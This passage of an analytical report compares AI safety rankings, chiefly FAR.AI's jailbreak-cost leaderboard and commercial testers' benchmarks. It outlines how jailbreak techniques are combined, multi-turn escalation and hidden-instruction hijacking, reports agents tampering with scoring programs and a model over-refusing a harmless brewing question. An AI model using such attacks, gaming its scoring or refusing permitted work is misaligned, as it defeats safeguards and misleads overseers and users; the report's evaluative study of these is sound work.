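| Meta | Stop development at critical risk, and don't release at high risk | Develop or release "with mitigations" |

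Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what several developers do, so it could be counterproductive for one developer to pause alone. This argument is serious because if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies.

Pausing only if rivals do becomes a problem when every company adopts that condition. Suppose four companies would each pause if the other three did. All four might prefer a joint pause to a race, but the race continues because none has promised to go first. The experts similarly said that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. By June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for some kind of pause. According to the institute, every such offer depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and none defined what would trigger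 a pause or who would judge it.

The grades barely reflected this retreat. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise between the December and July editions, and its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel credited the company for detailed risk levels and a commitment to outside reviews. Meta removed the word "Stop" in the same document that earned it the C-, its best grade. An average of several experts' overall impressions can easily hide the loss of one important promise. If reputation is supposed to keep companies to their word, the institute would do better to grade broken promises separately.

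### The case against the grades

A fair criticism of the grades is that companies can raise them with paperwork, and the institute largely concedes this. It says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work, can't verify what companies report, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. It responds that its survey gives every company a chance to fill the gaps. The experts also don't take policies at face value, as Meta's whistleblowing grade shows. Still, a company with strong safeguards would do badly if it published little about them, and one with weak safeguards could do quite well if it published a lot.

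SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, also publishes ratings of AI companies. It rates only their safety frameworks, which cover how they identify risks, set thresholds, respond when a model crosses one, and divide responsibility. These ratings rely even more on documents than the institute's grades do, but their narrower scope makes them easier to interpret, because readers are unlikely to mistake a rating of a framework for a test of a chatbot. The two systems aren't independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, and its own panel does only the grading. High ratings from both are therefore weaker evidence that a framework is good than two independent ratings would be.

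Axios also objected that several of the experts are very worried about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned a UN conference about AI around the time the report came out. The institute says it chose experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and admits their backgrounds shape their judgments. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

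Averaging the other five domains without Existential Safety gives an estimate of how much the focus on extreme risks affects the grades. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+. The order would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. The panel's worries about extreme risks seem to lower the grades more than they change the order, unless they also influenced the other five domains.

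The Future of Life Institute is also a campaign group, and its home page lists the Index beside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". To address concerns about bias, it leaves the grades to outsiders, searches for evidence on every company in the same way, and publishes that evidence. But it chooses the indicators, one of which records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that position and still have excellent safeguards.

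Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes open-weight developers, whose business customers can add whatever controls they need. This may be true of the fine-tuning indicator, but the privacy indicator favors open weights because customers can run the models themselves. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it committed to at a summit in Seoul, or why its model had the lowest HarmBench score of the eight tested. Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, noted in an interview for Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that xAI keeps its best models closed but scored about as badly as DeepSeek, which doesn't.

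### Tegmark's case for grading

The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that competition may reward companies for putting profit ahead of safety. It grades them to make their safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark said the companies' survey answers show "that they care", which he took as a sign that this approach works.

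Companies seem to care about how they look, but answering a survey takes little effort. Reputational pressure should produce easy, visible improvements first, and the record since 2025 fits that. More companies answer questions and frameworks have grown longer, but no company is willing to promise a pause regardless of what its rivals do. Tegmark does not expect reputation to be enough. He told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding safety standards for everyone can work.

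Binding rules would also make the Index's influence harder to detect. The institute has criticized most companies for lacking independent audits. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. If they comply, their next grades may well rise, but the government's deadline will be the main reason.

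## FAR.AI's ranking by the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. It ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Because every try costs money, a model that takes more tries to break gets a higher price.

### Building 1,500 attacks

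FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It adapted most of them, because developers tend to block the exact wording that circulates online. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text, and almost none of them work alone. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was surprised that many of the most effective ones "aren't technical at all", according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with him.

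There are more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced team member put together another 500, favoring techniques that tend to work. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. It used the companies' developer interfaces, so the test included any filters the companies apply there.

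The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields (radiological and nuclear weapons count as one). Half state a harmful purpose. Outside specialists reviewed the other half, which ask for technical details with little legitimate use.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested the combinations in three rounds to save money. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept those that worked on at least four. These then had to work on half of 24 new requests. FAR.AI ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%). The first round took 60,000 prompts per model, while running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000.

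An AI model graded each answer on whether it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details that FAR.AI had listed for that request. The third check is there because some newer models appear to agree and then give only safe advice. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of the grades and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published number.

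### What a jailbreak cost

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 | 0 |

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The published figures imply that it spent about $3,650 on Grok, which works out to about $58 for each of the 63 jailbreaks. For Gemini, about $5,000 for 18 jailbreaks works out to $278 each.

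Grok's ranking below Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. By Wilson's method, between 5.0% and 8.0% of all random combinations would work on Grok, compared with 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. In the first round, FAR.AI ran Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting and Grok and Gemini at their highest. This put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break.

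The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok, 12 times as often as random ones, and 46% of the time on Gemini, 26 times as often. Many of the 385 jailbreaks overlap, though. The expert reused the same few effective techniques and succeeded most in the fields where random search had also succeeded most. A developer that learned to block one of those techniques might stop dozens of the combinations.

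FAR.AI overstated one result in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, writing that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every field. According to the paper, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

A simple average also counts ten near-copies of one jailbreak as ten discoveries. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops on finding it:

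cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

This estimate discounts near-copies, and it includes the cost of confirming that a promising combination works reliably, which takes about 100 attempts. It gives these prices:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
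| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |

The choice of method can reverse the order of the fields. FAR.AI's launch post called hacking Grok's weakest field, at $24, a figure that appears to be the simple average. By the second estimate, hacking was the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok was jailbroken. The second method discounts near-copies and attacks that only just passed the 75% mark, so perhaps many of the successful hacking attacks were of these kinds.

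The order of the models is much more stable. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round and tested every combination in full would typically pay $925 to break Grok and $3,300 to break Gemini, and Grok stayed the cheapest under every assumption FAR.AI tried. The "hundredfold" spread in FAR.AI's publicity is less certain. By this second estimate, Claude and GPT cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini, in the fields where Grok and Gemini were broken.

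### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI couldn't divide its spending by zero jailbreaks, so it estimated a minimum price for Claude and GPT. Suppose that a share q of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − q)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000q).

When q is 0.3%, this chance is about 5%. If more than three combinations in 1,000 worked, FAR.AI would very probably have found one. An attacker would therefore need to try at least 333 combinations on average, and FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 implies that each would cost about $43.

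That is a minimum for the average attacker, and a lucky one could pay much less. If exactly three combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within 100 tries, for about $4,300.

The figure also reflects FAR.AI's search more than it reflects either model. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for every case in which it found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so the number can't show whether Claude is safer than GPT. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations and again found nothing, the minimum would have risen about tenfold without any change to the models.

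The zeros look accurate. FAR.AI's staff read 200 answers from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after reviewing the disputed cases, found no successful jailbreak that the grader had missed. The full test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

But FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt accordingly. Each one needs its own long search against the live model, which was too much to run for so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI concedes that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates the security of Claude and GPT more than that of Grok and Gemini, which the tested attacks broke anyway.

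FAR.AI had already shown that a score of zero can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment described on its *News* page, conventional attacks never succeeded against models protected by several layers of filters, but an attack that got past the layers one at a time succeeded 71% of the time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that testers had broken every leading system they tried, although the time some models lasted had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models within weeks, according to The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI's ranking is still useful, because a jailbreak that takes weeks of expert work will deter many more attackers than one that costs $58.

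### Why biology was harder to break

None of the four models had a universal jailbreak for biology. xAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, had ten when the expert chose the combinations. Grok 4.5 had none, but in each of the other four fields it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

The companies' filters show the same priorities. FAR.AI sent each model the harmful requests without a jailbreak and counted how many the companies blocked before the model wrote anything. Google blocked at least 97% of the biology requests but none about explosives or hacking. xAI blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and almost none about explosives or hacking. Anthropic blocked all the requests. OpenAI blocked most requests about biology and hacking and relatively few in the other fields. Its model withstood the attacks in those other fields anyway, so OpenAI must have relied on the model's training or on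 filters that act later.

Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, where they had also made most of their voluntary commitments, and that safeguards take about a year to get right. Dangerous biology is also easier to separate from legitimate work. Writing malware is a lot like ordinary programming, and coding tools bring in much of the companies' revenue, so a strict filter would annoy their best customers.

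FAR.AI may have failed to count a few biology jailbreaks, because the grader missed a third of the successful biology attacks in the answers that FAR.AI's staff checked. If it missed them at that rate in every test, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would be recorded as working on only about 48, short of the 54 it needed. But ten jailbreaks did pass for Grok 4.3, so the grader can't always have missed that many, and the filters are real.

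### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show how the new model compares with a rival's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

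FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. It requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date defenses, so that no attack built from the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with hacking or the weapons in the test. A model fails if people already know of such an attack or could easily find one. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard.

FAR.AI asks only for protection that other developers already provide. Its recommendations include filters on inputs and outputs, training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions, and monitoring of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Gleave considers this monitoring the best single defense, because even a jailbroken model tends to write down the harmful thing it is about to do. FAR.AI also recommends that developers test combinations of jailbreak techniques, since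 a model may resist each one alone but fail when an attacker uses several together.

The argument for the standard is that if two companies can stop these attacks, so can the others. The best evidence for this is that Google and xAI themselves already have strong safeguards for biology. FAR.AI concludes that weak security is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

That is persuasive about whether developers can meet the standard, but FAR.AI makes the work sound easier than it is. It says in one part of its paper that developers can do so "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", and in another that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic introduced its layered defenses with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed that July. A developer starting now could copy the general design but would still have to tune its own filters. For hacking,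 it would also have to accept losing some useful answers.

A developer could also try to meet the standard by training only against the 67 techniques. This would be less of a problem than with most tests, because attackers use these techniques and blocking them would stop some real attacks. But it would leave the developer unprepared for adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI plans to include in later versions.

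### Over-refusal and open-weight models

None of the 360 requests is harmless, so the leaderboard can't penalize over-refusal, which may partly explain Claude's result. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how people ferment sake, Anthropic's system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but together with Anthropic's 100% blocking rate, it suggests that the company restricts a very wide range of requests. FAR.AI could check by adding innocent questions from brewers, chemistry students and security staff.

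FAR.AI has also left open-weight models out of the first version while it works out a fair standard for them, and has promised a separate section. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

This omission weakens the case for the leaderboard more than FAR.AI's publicity suggests. According to the launch post, AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because an attacker refused by one model will try another. If that's right, fixing Grok and Gemini would send determined attackers to open-weight models, as Gleave expects. Fixing them would still help while closed models remain more capable than open-weight ones, and it would stop people who can't run a large model themselves.

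### Google's objection

FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication and sent Google and xAI the full conversations in which their models had failed. The companies' engineers therefore had what they needed to reproduce the attacks.

According to AInauten News' *It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models* (2026), a WIRED reporter watched the attacks, and WIRED asked all four developers for comment. Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI and xAI didn't respond.

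The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, has since proposed grading the severity of jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The proposal resembles the scoring system that security researchers use for software flaws.

FAR.AI already covers much of this. A universal jailbreak has to work widely within a field, and the price is a fair measure of how hard one is to find. But FAR.AI didn't measure how much an attacker gains. Its grader checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, and jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. Researchers at ETH Zurich found drops of up to 92% on mathematics, although a later study by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer models. The specialists who reviewed the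 requests also disagreed about whether some of the chemistry and explosives requests were feasible or clearly harmful.

Google's objection is therefore a reasonable warning against reading 231 as a count of catastrophes, but it doesn't explain the gap between companies. Even if many of Gemini's jailbreaks were minor, FAR.AI used the same attacks on Claude and GPT and found no jailbreaks of any severity.

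Developers also disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. Gleave says FAR.AI reported serious universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap", while another developer treated the same kind of finding as its most urgent problem. He didn't name either company. If developers differ that much in private, a common severity scale might be useful, provided that outsiders help to apply it.

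### Who pays FAR.AI

FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to its *News* page. Its main supporters include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, so some of FAR.AI's money is linked to the industry it ranks. Gleave used to work at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Adam Gleave*. Neither tie is a reason to expect a bad result for Google.

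FAR.AI more clearly stands to benefit from demand for testing. The European Commission's AI Office chose it in 2026 to assess leading models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI. Gleave told WIRED that the idea of AI companies regulating themselves "is nonsense", but in his paper he hopes that public comparisons will encourage developers to compete on safeguards.

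### The models that came next

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. Its July results cover Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI and Google have both released newer models since then.

Other testers' results suggest that xAI has improved. Grok 4.7 High ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with a security score of 93.31, where higher is better. Grok 4.5 scored only 45.20 in F5 Labs' August results. The evidence for Google is thinner. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt breaks Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, but these figures alone don't show whether it improved on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither tester used FAR.AI's attacks, so their scores can't be converted into the price of a jailbreak. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 would show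 whether that price has risen since July.

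## Rankings kept by commercial testing companies

Four companies that sell security, testing or data about AI also publish rankings of models: Cisco; F5, which sells security for websites and applications; Gray Swan, a testing start-up; and Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis both launched safety rankings on December 1, 2026. Together, the four companies cover far more models than the leaderboard kept by FAR.AI, a nonprofit. They also have more at stake commercially, because some of the developers they rank are their customers or partners.

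### Cisco's two tests of 15 models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model, in which the attacker might play a role, escalate gradually or reword a request that the model had refused. These are the attack success rates for nine of the models:

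| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Single-turn results alone would mislead a customer comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Gemini 3 Pro did much better in that test, but in the multi-turn test it was the second easiest of the 15 models to break, and Nova 2 Lite was the hardest. GPT-5.4 did very well against single messages, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about twice as often as against its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%).

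The single-turn and multi-turn tests seem to have used different requests, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure only the effect of a longer conversation. Conley and Chang's single-turn categories include profanity and specialized advice, while their multi-turn categories include murder and the exploitation of forests. Nova's better multi-turn scores may mean that it copes well with persistent attackers, or that the multi-turn requests happened to suit it.

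The multi-turn rates are also shares of attacks, and each conversation contained about five attacks. For GPT-5.4, 24.68% of attacks succeeded. About a quarter of its conversations would have produced a harmful answer if the attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, and about three quarters if they succeeded independently. A company worried about one persistent user would want the rate per conversation.

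Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, and their order is uncertain. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so a rate of 12% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, or more if attacks in the same conversation resemble each other. Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Opus 4.5 by just over three points, but two equally robust models would show a gap that large about 9% of the time, even if every attack were independent.

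A prompt that gets a model to swear counts as much as one that gets it to assist a criminal, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives dangerous help. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and they warn that the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Across all 15 models, 61% of the attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of those about bomb threats, but such differences are uncertain because each model faced only about five attacks per subject.

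The comparison between the two Grok settings avoids most of these problems. Conley and Chang ran the same tests on both, and with reasoning on, the multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower and the single-turn rate about 10 points lower. This is better evidence about reasoning than the earlier comparisons of DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which were separate models. It also agrees with FAR.AI's view that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break. A business that turns reasoning off to save time or money may not realize that this also weakens the model's safeguards, so Conley and Chang want developers to publish the effect of such settings.

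Conley and Chang also cite a meta-analysis finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer may therefore score better by releasing a more capable model, without doing any extra work on safeguards. One way to check for this is to show ability and security side by side, as F5 does.

### F5's monthly score

F5 updates its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) every month. It acquired the index in 2025 when it bought CalypsoAI, a security start-up. CalypsoAI's designers had objected to counting all successful attacks equally, so the score also reflects how severe the harm is, how complicated the attack has to be, and how much effort the easiest way past the model's safeguards requires. Complying with a plain request for something dangerous lowers a model's score more than complying with an elaborate jailbreak about something minor.

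The score runs up to 100, and higher is better. Because the score is weighted, a 98 doesn't mean that 2% of attacks succeeded. Readers also can't tell from the score whether a model failed often in small ways or rarely in serious ones.

F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) added 16 models to the ranking. Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5, came first with 98.01, and xAI's flagship, Grok 4.5, came last with 45.20. Anthropic took the top four places. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97.62 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.40, so a customer choosing among Anthropic's models would learn almost nothing from their CASI scores. F5 Labs said Fable 5's lead was smaller than it looked.

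Fable 5 led in both capability and security. Grok 4.5 was the most capable xAI model on F5's board, but it scored 25 points lower for security than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, which had scored 70.28. CASI therefore evidently measures more than a model's capability.

Some open-weight models show the same mismatch between ability and security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 for ability and 24th for security, with a score of 74.65. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 ranked sixth and tenth for ability but 28th and 22nd for security. M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, did better, ranking ninth for ability and tenth for security. Because M3 did well and the closed Grok 4.5 came last, F5 Labs concluded that the mismatch depends more on the model than on whether its weights are open.

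A monthly ranking can show quick changes that an annual report would miss. On F5's later leaderboard, Grok 4.7 High scored 93.31, which is 48 points above Grok 4.5's score. Someone who had rejected xAI's models in August because of their CASI scores would have had good reason to reconsider them by December.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan collects attacks by paying members of the public to break models. It opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants in the first competition often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. They needed many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but usually succeeded within about a day.

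By December 2026 Gray Swan had held 19 contests covering 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants don't know which company's model they are attacking, so their opinion of a company can't affect how hard they attack its model.

In the contest that ended on November 27, attempts to break OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate among 24 models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 11.4%.

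These rates depend on who is attacking and what they do after a success. In one set of contest figures that Gray Swan publishes, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 1,179 of those people broke a model, averaging 133 breaks each. A contestant who finds a trick that works on one model has a reason to keep using it there, which could raise that model's rate without revealing a new weakness. Paid contests are therefore better for finding attacks than for measuring small differences between models.

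### From contests to a tracker

For the Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and run them on new models themselves, using attacks that came from the contests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks. Those for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models and include single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt breaks the model, and this chance is easier to interpret with the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

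k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p).

| Model | Chemical: one attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: one attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 49 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

An attacker could make 49 attempts in an afternoon, so an attack could still succeed even though all six rates look low. The counts are rough because real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Gray Swan itself found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

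The contests produce adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard. But when Gray Swan replays an attack on a model other than the one the contestant adapted it to, the attack is no longer adaptive. The tracker probably includes more inventive attacks than a collection taken from research papers would, but it can't measure how long a new model would withstand a person who is studying its replies.

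The weakest models differ from one benchmark to another. Faisal reports that on one benchmark, attackers hijacked Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time by hiding instructions in material it read. (He describes this as a share of 15 attempts, but no share of 15 comes to 94.3%, so it is probably the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.) Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

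Grok 4.7's 50.9% shows why one security score shouldn't be given too much weight. F5 ranked a version of the model third for resistance to attack, but a model that resists attackers can still cheat its user.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

If a developer made its model refuse every question about chemistry, none of Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse would get worse. Artificial Analysis built its Safety Index to deal with this problem. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index gives each model harmful and harmless requests about the same kind of harm, then combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers.

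The index covers 56 models and has five parts. Four are versions of the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaks. The company limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including child abuse and help with chemical or nuclear weapons. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This should help it avoid the problem Chouldechova and colleagues found, where testers counted a question about dating apps as harmful.

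Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than harmless answers. If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on refusals, an ordinary weighted average is

score = 100 × [wR + (1 − w)C].

The choice of w can decide which model wins. The models and weights in this example are invented:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.9 |
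|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 98% | 60% | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| Balanced model | 92% | 97% | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Program that always says no | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 90.0 |

With a weight of 0.7, the cautious model loses 12 points for refusing 40% of harmless requests, and the balanced model wins easily. With a weight of 0.9, the cautious model loses only 4 points and comes first. The two models would tie at a weight of about 0.86. A very high weight also brings back the problem the index should solve, because a program that refuses every request then scores almost as well as a useful model.

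Any choice of weight reflects a judgment about how bad harmful answers are compared with wrongful refusals. With a weight of 0.9, an extra percentage point of harmful answers counts against a model as much as nine points of wrongly refused harmless requests. That may be reasonable for requests about nerve agents, where one answer could contribute to many deaths, but it would be hard to defend for a test that mostly covered swearing.

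Scale Labs gives each model two scores on FORTRESS, a test covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. One score measures risky answers and the other measures over-refusal, so Scale Labs doesn't have to decide how much weight each deserves. It also sorts the models into four groups: safe but overly cautious, useful but easy to misuse, good at both, and bad at both. A hospital and a games company could then apply their own weights. But two scores don't produce a single winner, so they are less likely to make headlines.

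Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without filters. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models had a similar imbalance. Artificial Analysis says it is simulating a motivated attacker, who would have no reason to add a filter. This method makes sense for measuring what an attacker could get, but the company also wants the index to help businesses choose a model. A bank that downloads an open-weight model would probably add filters, so the index is likely to underrate the safeguards the bank would have.

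### What sellers of defenses gain

Cisco and F5 sell products that protect AI systems, and a business is more likely to buy them if it thinks the models' own safeguards are inadequate. A tester can make models look less safe without falsifying anything, by choosing harder prompts, counting milder answers as harmful, or writing a more alarming title. Each choice may be defensible by itself.

The subtitle of Conley and Chang's report, *How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure*, fairly describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning. But eight of the 15 models had multi-turn attack success rates below 17%, and the three Amazon models had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one. Conley and Chang sensibly suggest that businesses commission independent multi-turn tests if developers won't publish the results, though Cisco could gain business from this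 advice.

The report gives readers much of what they need to question its subtitle. Conley and Chang give margins of error, separate the well-supported results from the thin ones, and say that the ranking could change with new attacks or new versions of the models. Three of Anthropic's models scored above 97 out of 100, which weakens F5's results as an advertisement for additional protection, though the results make a better case for protecting Grok 4.5 or GLM-5.2.

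A company that sells defenses has a reason to make every model look weak, but usually little reason to favor one developer over another. Its bias should therefore affect the overall level of the scores more than their order. If Cisco's prompts were too harsh, they were too harsh for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that alone would not explain the 62-point gap between them in the multi-turn test.

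This argument is weaker when the seller also works with a developer. In November 2026, Cisco announced that it was adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense, its product for testing and protecting AI systems, according to Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026). Cisco now has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to look good. The announcement came almost six months after Conley and Chang's report, so it is weak evidence of bias in those results, but this commercial interest could affect Cisco's later rankings, including the leaderboard it updates continually on the AI Defense site.

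### What suppliers to developers gain

Gray Swan's incentives are different because it sells private tests to the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look for weaknesses in their models before release. Kahn reports that it also runs private contests for developers, where vetted contestants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models that lack their usual safeguards. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a public contest on agent hijacking in autumn 2026. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with NVIDIA.

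A developer that felt unfairly treated could take its business elsewhere or stop giving Gray Swan early access to its models, which Gray Swan needs for its private work. This gives Gray Swan a reason to be gentle with its customers, or at least to avoid surprising them.

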